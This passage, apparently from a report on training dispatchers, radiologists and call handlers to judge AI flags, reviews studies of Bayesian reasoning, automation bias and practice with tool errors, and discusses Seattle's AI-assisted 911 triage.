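Researchers call counts like those above "natural frequencies". They start from one group of people and keep the base rate visible. The format helps even without teaching. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite an estimate that about 4% of people solve such problems when the figures are probabilities and about 24% when they are natural frequencies.

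Early studies of teaching were very encouraging. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which one group learned to turn probabilities into counts and another learned Bayes' rule as a formula. Five weeks later, the group that learned counts still got 90% of problems right, while the formula group had dropped from about 65% to 20%. Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students with the theorem, tables or diagrams of counts. All did equally well at first, but those who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems four weeks later.

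Larger and more recent studies suggest much of the gain fades. In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues gave 515 law and medical students one of four half-hour courses or no course. The students had to calculate a nearly exact answer from probabilities, without a diagram. These are the estimated shares of correct answers for students with average school maths results, who all started at about 15%.

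| Course | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree, as taught in schools | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with counts | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

A double tree splits the whole group by condition and then by test result, as in the Copenhagen example, and then regroups the same counts under "positive" and "negative". A unit square shows the groups as areas. The double tree clearly worked better, and straight after the course it helped students who were weaker at maths as much as stronger ones. Its benefit may have lasted better partly because students could still draw it. After eight weeks, half of the students who had learned the double tree still sketched one with counts, compared with 22% for the unit square.

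Kim and colleagues found little overall difference between teaching with counts and teaching with formulas. They randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to a 15-minute video on one or the other. Accuracy rose from 69% to about 87% in both groups, then fell back to around 70% a month later. Among students who had never studied the subject, those who learned with counts scored higher a month later (75% against 59%). The formula video also used a table of counts to explain the formulas, which may have narrowed the gap. Most call handlers will be new to the subject, so counts are probably better for them.

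Teaching people to use counts works best if they also receive the figures as counts. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 medical students before and after an hour's class. Correct answers rose from 36% to 64% when the figures were given as probabilities, and from 68% to 89% when they were given as counts (natural frequencies). The study had no untrained group and the students answered the same two questions both times, so practice may account for some of the gain. The class is easy to copy, with ten minutes of explanation, thirty of group exercises on real tests and twenty of discussion. A service could follow it with a card that gives the tool's local record in counts.

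Practice alone may help considerably. Pighin and colleagues had 256 members of the public solve problems about either positive or negative test results, all presented in natural frequencies. Some also got highlighted text or an animation, and were told whether each answer was right. Everyone improved, most of the gain remained after 8 to 10 days, and it carried over to the kind of result they had not practised. The extra help made no consistent difference. People found negative results no harder than positive ones, which suggests that a course can teach staff what a missing flag means as easily as what a flag means.

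All of these studies used written problems that supplied the numbers. When a flag appears, a dispatcher doesn't have the numbers and can't work them out on paper, so better arithmetic may not change what she does. She is likely to remember, at most, a rough expectation such as "two flags in eleven are right, and some arrests get no flag." Since the effects of even the better courses faded within a couple of months, a ten-minute refresher with the latest local counts is probably more useful than a longer first lesson.

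## General AI courses and practice with the tool's errors

A dispatcher who remembers that two flags in eleven are right still has to decide whether to trust the one on her screen. Her employer can teach her in a general course that AI makes mistakes, show her where this particular tool tends to go wrong, or have her practise on cases and tell her afterwards where the tool was wrong. General courses are the easiest to buy because one course covers every tool, but there is little evidence that they stop people from being misled by a wrong flag. The evidence for practice is better, though most of it comes from small experiments with students.

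### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial to measure how far physicians over-rely on a chatbot. All 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which gives the trial's results.

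Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the physicians had recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the chatbot.

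Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 8.3 to 19.7. The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger, because 14 points is an average over all six cases and only three were flawed. If the errors didn't affect the other three, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on the flawed cases.

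All the physicians in the trial took the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show that the course was useless, because untrained physicians might have lost more than 14 points. The trial also had no group without the chatbot. Even a physician who spotted every error would have had less help than a colleague who received correct recommendations, so some of the 14-point loss may reflect missing help rather than automation bias.

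In a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians in Pakistan took AI training, and half of them could then use a chatbot on diagnostic cases. Those with the chatbot scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points, in about the same time per case. The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they either rejected some of its good advice or failed to draw it out. Because both groups had the training, the trial measured the value of the chatbot and not of the course, although the abstract presents the result as a reason for AI education.

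Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in response to Qazi's trial that wrong human advice misleads doctors too. The experiment that Sánchez cites supports them, because physicians lost about as much accuracy when the wrong advice was labelled as a human expert's as when it was labelled as an AI's. Hospitals still have to prepare staff for wrong flags, even if a colleague's mistakes would mislead them just as badly.

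Their second point, which matters more to a trainer, is an argument for calibrated trust over general scepticism. Calibrated trust means relying on a tool more where it is accurate and less where it is not. The 27.5 points suggest how much doctors could lose through general scepticism. If a course made them distrust everything the chatbot produced, they might lose more from ignoring good advice than they gained from avoiding bad advice. But calibrated trust is harder to teach, because people have to know when the tool is likely to be wrong, which a general course cannot teach them.

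Specific warnings don't seem to be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even though they knew the system was unreliable. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group has since tried showing a prompt alongside the advice, which changes the display rather than the training.

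People may also be unable to tell when AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI, then a practice case in which they ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They had noticed that the AI changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. The pilot had no group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped, but the results suggest that someone has to tell trainees which changes of mind were mistakes.

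### Showing people where this tool goes wrong

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of training onboarding. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, built it around examples. People read passages from Wikipedia and either answered a question themselves or pressed a button to let an AI system answer. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Each of nine lessons had four steps:

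1. The person answered a question or left it to the AI.
2. The screen showed the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. It then showed two contrasting examples and some typical words, so that the person could see how far the lesson applied.
4. The person wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI.

Only 25 of 50 people wrote the right rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at those about musicians. Those with the right rules later scored 62.8 out of 100 for their answers, against 53.5 for those without. People who can work out the rules may also be better at the questions, which could explain part of the gap. Overall, the taught group did about as well as an untaught one (58.2 against 57.6), although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding.

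Half of the learners could not find the rule, so the next version supplied it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group in words. Learners tried an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, then read the general rule and looked through similar cases. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

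The method improved accuracy on one task but not on another. When people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, onboarding raised their accuracy with the AI from 77.2% to 82.6%. People alone and the AI alone each scored about 79%. A simpler version, with practice and feedback but no general rules, reached 80.4%, which was not a significant gain. On multiple-choice questions, onboarding made no difference (74.4% with it, 75.0% without). The researchers suspected this was because the AI was far better than people at those questions and its explanations often revealed its uncertainty.

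*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the failure on multiple-choice questions. The researchers found that the algorithm had described the AI's weak spots poorly. They also questioned the use of accuracy as the measure, because someone may realise that the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer. They therefore asked 20 people, before and after teaching, whether they would use the AI for each question, and 18 got better at predicting its failures.

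Teaching made people better at predicting the AI's failures in elementary mathematics, where they were right 60% of the time before it and 92% after. But it made them worse on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the figure fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the rules to questions that the rules did not fit. The gains are probably larger than a call centre should expect, because the participants were doctoral students and their friends, and they saw the same questions both times.

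Some operators can learn to spot a likely error without being able to correct it. A radiologist who knows that the software is less accurate on elbows can read those images herself. A call handler with no clinical background may learn when to doubt a flag but still have no better way to judge the call, so the course also has to tell him whom to ask.

#### Choosing which weak spots to teach

Staff can remember only a few of a tool's weak spots. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing which ones to teach. Coverage is the share of all the tool's errors that fall within a pattern. For example, if a department audits 1,000 X-rays and finds that its fracture software was wrong on 40, a pattern's coverage is the share of those 40 errors that fall within it. The error ratio is the number of cases in the pattern that the tool got wrong, divided by the number it got right.

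| Pattern | Images | Software wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 60 | 480 | 20 | 50% | 0.04 |
| Children's elbows | 48 | 12 | 30% | 0.33 |
| Limbs in plaster | 6 | 4 | 10% | 2.0 |

Half of the software's 40 errors are in patients over 60, but it is right on 96% of those patients' images, so a warning about them would mostly cause needless doubt. Children's elbows are worth teaching because the software gets one in four wrong. Plaster casts are rare, but they are worth teaching too because the rule fits in one sentence. If no error falls into both of these groups, together they account for 16 of the 40 errors.

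The other 24 errors fit neither of those patterns, and radiologists can catch them only by searching every image properly. The share of errors outside any teachable pattern may grow as tools improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching for an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. They found only one for the stronger GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of that model's errors.

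### Letting people meet the errors

The clearest evidence for practice with errors comes from a Berlin study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). It used an earlier version of the spacecraft life-support simulation, in which the aid both raised the alarm and identified the cause. The 23 engineering students whose results were analysed first learned to find faults without the aid, then practised with it on ten faults.

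All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, it worked perfectly for one group and missed two of the ten faults for the other. The second group had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute stretch, so they could not overlook the misses. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, and the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of the 14 faults that occurred.

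| | Only warned | Warned, and met two misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The percentages for the first missed fault correspond to about eight of ten students in one group and two of eleven in the other. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few students.

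The gap almost disappeared at the second miss. One miss during the test had apparently taught the warned students about as much as the practice had taught the others. The benefit of the training was therefore that the first miss happened during practice, where it did no harm. The benefit could be greater at work, because a radiologist may never hear about the fractures she overlooks.

#### One kind of error does not prepare people for another

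At the fourteenth fault, the aid raised the alarm correctly but named the wrong cause. About 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, even though all of them had recently seen the aid fail. The rate was almost the same across the groups, but this comparison is weak because even the warned students had experienced two misses by then.

The first nine faults are a fairer test of the training, because the practice was still the only difference between the groups. Both groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally poorly during these faults, opening about 60% of the readings they needed. Experiencing misses made students watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully.

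In a companion study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid instead gave false diagnoses during practice but missed nothing. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they did not look for problems more when it reported none. Reichenbach and colleagues then showed that one earlier false diagnosis also made people less likely to follow the next.

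Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should cover every function of an automated system and how each can fail. For a recognition tool, this means practising with both false alarms and misses. A course that shows trainees only false alarms may not improve how they search when the tool flags nothing.

This goes a little beyond what the experiments tested. The false diagnoses in Berlin named the wrong cause of a real fault, whereas a false alarm flags something that isn't there. In the experiments by Dixon and by Wiczorek, false alarms, unlike the false diagnoses, made people trust the aid less when it raised no alarm. This may be because an aid that names the wrong cause was still right to raise the alarm. Practice with false alarms might therefore lead trainees to search more when there is no flag, but a trainer shouldn't rely on it, because that wider distrust also made people worse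 at their other tasks.

#### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on, conflict with this claim less than they seem to, because practice with misses reduced the error but did not prevent it. Two of the eleven students who had practised with misses still overlooked the first one in the test. The evidence for the claim is stronger for instructions, since most of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the fault.

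The Berlin experiments have limits. The participants were engineering students, and a fault occurred about every seven minutes, far more often than a dispatcher hears a cardiac arrest. In the 2008 experiment, the test followed the practice on the same day, so the result does not show how long the benefit lasts. Skill at finding faults without the aid may also matter. About 20% of the students with no earlier failure followed the false diagnosis in Reichenbach's experiment, compared with 74% in 2008. Reichenbach's students had first passed a test of finding faults without the aid, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the gap.

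#### Why trainees need the right answer

People learn from a tool's error only if they find out it was an error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer each time adjusted how much they followed an AI system to match its accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers expected this to be harder without feedback, since people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn to check AI output, likewise applies only to practice with correct feedback.

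*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers assessed X-rays of arms and hands without ever being shown the right answers. They judged each image unaided, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had used, and then saw its verdict with a percentage confidence. The "feedback" in the title refers to this AI output. The AI got only 12 of the 21 examinations right.

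Participants' accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when the AI was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong, though the fall could be due to chance. On the examinations the AI got wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3.

Average trust fell by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 5 in both groups, after only three examinations each. Some people dropped out before the last rating, which may account for part of the fall. Participants trusted the AI less but had not learned which of its verdicts to trust. A training session can use the same sequence of judgements, but it also has to give trainees the correct answers.

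### A 90-minute session

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, suggests that clinicians make their own assessment first and practise with deliberately wrong AI advice. It doesn't describe or test a training session. A session for radiologists whose software marks fractures could take 90 minutes and use 40 X-rays.

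The trainer takes the images from the department's own archive, choosing patients whose later scans or follow-up settled whether there was a fracture. The errors should be ones the software really made. Some should come from the weak spots the department has decided to teach, such as children's elbows, and some should not, so that trainees don't learn to search carefully only when they see an elbow.

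The session opens with ten minutes on what the software covers and its local record in counts. The trainees then work through 24 images in this order:

1. The trainee reads the image without the software, marks any fracture, and records how sure she is from 0 to 100.
2. The software's output appears, either as a mark or as a message that it found nothing.
3. She looks at the image again, starting with any marked area, and records a final judgement.
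4. The screen shows the true answer and the evidence for it, such as a later CT scan.

Suppose she sees a faint line in a wrist and records a fracture with a confidence of 60. The software finds nothing. She looks again, decides that the line is a blood vessel and changes her answer to normal. She is then shown a scan from ten days later, in which the fracture is plainly visible. Because her first judgement was recorded, the trainer can see that she had found the fracture and changed her answer because of the software's result. If only her final answer had been recorded, the trainer would know only that she had missed a fracture, and might send her to practise reading wrists.

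Each combination of answers calls for a different conversation.

| First judgement | Software | Final judgement | What to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance: what she saw at first, and why she gave it up |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Which evidence settled it |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance: whether she looked at the marked area again |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Whether she confirmed the finding or copied it |
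| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | How to read this kind of image, with or without software |

#### Working with the software on

In those 24 cases, the trainee always searches the image before learning that the software found nothing. Many radiologists instead see the software's marks from the start. Searching first gives trainees good practice in resolving disagreements with the software, but little chance to notice that they search less thoroughly when it is running.

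The trainee therefore reads the remaining 16 images as she would at work. The software's marks appear with each image, she gives one judgement, and nobody corrects her until the end. The trainer sets a time limit and occasionally interrupts with a question from a ward, because competing tasks make complacency more likely. This part copies the Berlin practice, where students also encountered the software's misses while they were busy and learned about them afterwards. It takes about 20 minutes, and the first part takes 40.

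#### The debrief

The last 20 minutes are for discussion. The trainer starts with the misses from the second part, since trainees who overlooked them don't yet know they did. Each trainee then reviews the cases where she changed her mind and sees how many changes helped and how many did harm. The trainer should bring these counts, because Hayden's students could not tell the helpful changes from the harmful ones by intuition.

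Each trainee finishes by writing one rule for her own work, such as "I finish searching every elbow before I look at the marks." The trainer reads the rules before anyone leaves, because half of the learners in Mozannar's study drew the wrong lesson from good examples. Anyone who got a kind of case wrong tries another of the same kind about a week later, using a new image because a repeated one would test her memory.

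### How many errors to include

Suppose the department's records show the following for every 100 X-rays. The last column gives a mix for the session.

| | Ordinary work, 100 images | Session, 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 18 | 11 |
| False alarms | 8 | 5 |
| Misses | 2 | 4 |
| Correct silences | 72 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 69% |
| Chance of a fracture when there is no flag | 1 in 37 | 1 in 6 |

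The trainer puts seven correct flags, three false alarms, two misses and 12 images correctly left unflagged in the first part, and the rest in the second. Flags are as reliable as they are at work, so trainees have no reason to change how they weigh them. Only misses are more frequent. At the usual rate, the 24 images without a flag would contain less than one miss on average, and many trainees would see none.

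Four misses should be enough, since two made a large difference in Berlin and a single false diagnosis was enough in Reichenbach's experiment. Adding more would bring little benefit and increase the risks.

The main risk is under-reliance. If a trainer makes half of the flags wrong to produce a memorable session, trainees may reasonably conclude that flags are right only half the time. Back at work, where 69% of flags are right, they would then dismiss some that show real fractures. Including too many misses could also lead trainees to ask for needless second opinions on many images that the software had rightly left unmarked.

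Several findings suggest that this could happen. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people first watched an AI system draw diagrams, and the researchers randomly varied how many errors it made. Those who saw more errors were willing to pay less to use it. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a tool make errors, even though it was performing as well as anyone should have expected.

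Telling trainees that the session contains more misses than usual is fair, but it may not be enough. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a stated accuracy figure affected people's trust at first, but much less once they had watched the system at work. The trainer could follow the session with a short set of images in which misses are only as common as in ordinary use, so that trainees finish by seeing the software's usual record. Rejecting a correct flag should count as an error in the scores, just as accepting a false one does. Otherwise the safest strategy in the session is to disagree with the software whenever in doubt.

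The same principle gives a very different mix for other tools. A realistic set for Copenhagen's dispatchers would have about nine false alarms for every two correct flags. A session with equal numbers of each would have the opposite fault, because it would teach dispatchers to expect flags to be correct far more often than they are.

Seeing some of the tool's errors in training may help staff keep trusting it later. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, a second failure lowered people's trust less than the first. A radiologist who has seen the software miss a fracture during training may be less likely to give up on it when she finds that it has missed one in a patient.

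## Training for live calls and for flags about emotion or vulnerability

A dispatcher has to judge a prompt, a flag that appears during a call, while listening, speaking and typing. She can't replay the recording while someone waits for help, and she may never learn the outcome.

The call handler can, however, ask the caller for new evidence, so training for live calls should teach a quick way to do this mid-conversation.

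### A drill for prompts

1. Notice the prompt. The dispatcher reads it at the next pause and does not mention it to the caller.
2. Ask one question that would confirm or refute it.
3. Act on the answer.
4. Record the reason, with a single tap during the call and a few words afterwards.

The service should choose the question in advance for each kind of prompt. "Is he all right?" is a poor choice for cardiac arrest, because a caller could answer "I don't know" whether the patient is in arrest or has fainted.

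A checklist from a trial of dispatcher training, published in *Protocol*, helps with the second and third steps. Dispatchers had to ask about consciousness and normal breathing, whatever the caller said the problem was. They had to follow up a vague answer, but stop after at most two unclear answers about consciousness or two "not normal" answers about breathing. Without such a limit, a careful dispatcher could keep checking while the patient's heart has stopped.

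Suppose a man calls about his father and says, "I think he's having a fit." The father is not responding, and the son says he is "sort of breathing". The prompt appears while the dispatcher is typing the address. She says, "Watch his chest and say 'now' every time he takes a breath." The son says "now", then says it again about ten seconds later. She tells him, "He needs you to push on his chest. Help is coming, and I'll talk you through it." She taps "confirmed: breathing" and starts the instructions. After the call she adds "unresponsive, ten seconds between breaths".

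In another call, a woman says her sister has collapsed in a hot kitchen and "isn't breathing right". The same prompt appears. The dispatcher says, "Ask her what her name is." The caller replies, "She says it's Maria, and she wants some water." Someone who can answer is not in cardiac arrest, so the dispatcher taps "not confirmed: awake and speaking". Maria may still be seriously ill, so the dispatcher also asks about her breathing and tells the caller to speak up at once if Maria stops responding. If she does, the dispatcher checks again.

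Practice calls should also include arrests that trigger no prompt, and prompts that appear after the caller has already answered the question clearly. A trainer could start with just the caller and the prompt, then add typing and finally a radio message from a crew. This order is sensible but untested, as no trial seems to have tested any training in responding to prompts on live calls. The Copenhagen and Swedish trials tested only the software.

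### Simulated callers

The best evidence for simulated callers comes from training with actors. Meischke, Painter and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol*, describe the design of a randomised trial in which dispatchers practised on mock cardiac arrest calls. The trial enrolled 157 dispatchers from thirteen 911 centres and offered one group four sessions over a year. In test calls afterwards, the trained group did better than the other dispatchers on six of nine skills and started resuscitation instructions after 73 seconds, compared with 91.

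The results from real calls are encouraging but weaker. In the more difficult arrests, dispatchers who had completed at least three sessions recognised the need for resuscitation 68% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else. Those who completed most of the sessions may have been keener to begin with, and only six centres supplied recordings.

Role-play takes a lot of staff time. In Nashville, it took experienced dispatchers at least 84 working hours for a class of about twelve, according to Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024) in *Sim911*. Only four of the 33 practice scenarios they reviewed featured vulnerable callers, such as people with limited English. They built a simulator in which a language model plays the caller, and 90% of participants in a user study rated it at least as good as training led by people, although these ratings are opinions and don't measure skill.

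*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports that 190 people used a later version in 1,120 sessions over six months. Trainers choose the emergency and the caller's age, emotional state and command of English. After the call, the software lists which steps of the centre's protocol the trainee completed or missed. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and moved on without checking it. About 28% of the errors that users reported turned out to be their own mistakes. The other reports may have been justified, so someone should listen to the recording before deciding whether the trainee or the software was right.

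Chen and Ma acknowledge that they have not yet measured whether the practice improves work on live calls. There is even less evidence for the system that Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested in *PACE*, which chooses each trainee's next practice call. Software-simulated trainees reached competence 19.5% faster with it than with rival methods. Experienced training officers agreed with about 95% of its choices, which suggests that it can imitate a trainer's judgement but not that people learn more with it.

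Small centres may gain the most from simulated calls, because their staff rarely handle some kinds of emergency. Police1 describes a five-person centre in Michigan that has used AI callers since 2025 and plans to give new staff an hour of practice at the end of each shift. One recruit said the simulator had built her confidence, but the centre has not published a measure of its effect.

These simulators teach people to handle calls, not to work with a recognition tool. A centre that wanted to teach the drill would have to add the tool's prompts to the practice calls and include false alarms and misses.

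### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

The Seattle Fire Department launched a nurse line in February 2022 to relieve pressure on its crews (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has listened to every 911 medical call and suggested which callers dispatchers should transfer to the nurse line. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) revealed the use of the software in *The Seattle Times* in June 2026. The department had not told callers about it.

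Accepting a false alarm is more dangerous in Seattle than it was in Copenhagen, where it usually meant sending a needless ambulance. In Seattle, it means that the dispatcher transfers someone who needs an ambulance to a call centre in Texas. The nurses there can order one, but it may take hours. In the drill, dispatchers therefore have to ask a question that could reveal a reason to reject the prompt, such as a symptom that makes waiting dangerous. If the answer stays unclear, the safer default is to keep the patient in the emergency system.

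Referrals to the nurse line rose by 32%. Corti had announced 50%, and the department corrected the figure in May 2026. The rise suggests that the prompts changed dispatchers' decisions, though without a comparison group other causes are possible. It doesn't show whether the new decisions were better, because some or all of the extra callers referred may have needed an ambulance. The department had no outcome measures to share. The city also doesn't track how long patients wait for ambulances that the nurses order, so dispatchers and their trainers can't learn from the worst mistakes.

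The department's medical director had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but dispatchers continued to refer callers at different rates, perhaps because some follow the prompts more readily than others. Training could teach an agreed list of answers that rule out a transfer, which might narrow the differences. Beekman reports that dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a prompt but does not describe any training in how to judge one.

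Some accounts wrongly connect the prompts with a death. In 2022, Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after her 911 call went to the nurse line, and was later found dead. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated summary, states that Corti's software contributed to delays and to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. According to the department's dates, Hogan's call came at least eleven months before the live prompts began, so they could not have affected it. Corti's chief executive has written that AI has given Seattle real-time support since 2019, but the department says it first used the AI only to check completed calls. EMS1 reported that the city and the ambulance contractor also disputed that the wait had killed her.

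The contractor settled the lawsuit in summer 2026. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the city council questioned the department in September, and that officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the software. In November, FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) described a 2019 memo warning of bias linked to accent, disability and race. Experts called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, an AI-assisted summary, adds that the university has given no results or timetable and that the mayor's office has promised an update on the city's AI in early 2027.

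Nearby Snohomish County uses a different kind of tool, one that shows check marks for the details a dispatcher has collected, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. A wrong check mark could cause an omission error. If one appeared as soon as the dispatcher asked about breathing, she might move on without a clear answer, much as the Nashville trainee did with the address.

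### Why distress is harder to verify than cardiac arrest

An ambulance crew can confirm a cardiac arrest within minutes of arriving, but there is no similar test for distress. Developers usually need people to label recordings or actors to perform emotions, so a claim of 90% accuracy may mean only that the software agreed with the labellers. If one listener hears distress, another hears impatience and the caller says he was just tired, there is no registry to check who is right.

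Anger presents the same problem, since people also raise their voices because they are deaf or the line is bad. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, so vulnerability is not an emotion. A recently bereaved man may sound calm while he agrees to a loan he can't afford, so staff should not be reassured when a tool that analyses tone raises no flag.

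Suicide risk can mean that a caller is thinking about suicide now, which he can tell staff, or that he may later die by suicide, which nobody can observe in advance. Deaths by suicide are rare, so most flags predicting them will be false alarms. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) found that, for most models predicting deaths, no more than 1% of flags were right. The review did not test voice analysis on crisis lines, but the problem of predicting rare events is the same.

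Trainers often can't confirm what a real caller felt or intended, but in role-play the actor's brief specifies it. A brief might state that a caller sounds cheerful but plans to kill himself tonight, or that another caller is shouting because she is in a noisy street. The trainer then scores trainees on whether they found out this fact, not on whether they agreed with the flag.

No published study seems to have tested training for staff who receive flags about emotion, suicide risk or vulnerability. *VicSim* (2025), a paper on simulating victims who report safety incidents, calls for more research on training dispatchers in emotional support.

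The nearest evidence comes from a randomised trial of suicide-prevention training at 17 American crisis centres, which did not involve AI. In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2013), Gould, Cross and colleagues analysed 1,507 calls. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors were more likely to seem less suicidal and more hopeful by the end. However, the trained counsellors did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly, so a course that improves conversations may not improve how well staff judge flags.

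### Accents, languages and disabilities

A tool that misunderstands certain callers will flag them less accurately. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, argues that nobody can rely on a flagging tool until someone has tested it on all the accents, ages and disabilities likely among callers.

Most of the measurements concern transcription. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested five companies' systems in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) and found about 35 errors per 100 words for Black American speakers, compared with 19 for white speakers. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that OpenAI's transcription software invented phrases in about 1% of recordings, and did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Current systems probably make fewer errors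 on average, but that does not show that the gap between groups has closed.

Much less is known about flags based on tone. Normal pitch, pace and loudness vary between languages, and Parkinson's disease can make a voice quiet and flat. Seattle's software reportedly uses words, pace and tone, so errors in any of them could affect it. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that in 2019 the city's technology officer recommended ways to reduce such bias, but that the recommendations led to almost no changes.

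An operator who struggles to understand a caller should assume that the tool may also be less reliable for that caller, and should give less weight to both a flag and its absence. Short questions and an interpreter will help more than the tool. Trainees can practise this with AI callers that have different accents, but measuring the tool's accuracy for real people with those accents requires recordings of real callers.

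### What to say to a flagged caller

An operator should respond to what the caller has said and not mention the flag. A caller who hears that a computer has flagged him as distressed may feel watched, and he learns nothing useful. These suggestions come from ordinary good practice, and nobody seems to have tested them with AI flags.

| Flag | What the operator could say | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
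| Distress | "That sounds hard. What would help most right now?" | "Our system says you're upset." |
| Anger | "What went wrong, and what do you need from us?" | "Please calm down." |
| Suicide risk | "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" | Hinting at the subject, or waiting for another flag |
| Vulnerability | "Is there anything that would make this easier for you?" | "You've been identified as vulnerable." |

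Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), and none found that asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts, though many people worry that a direct question could plant the idea. A false alarm therefore does little harm if it leads only to a question.

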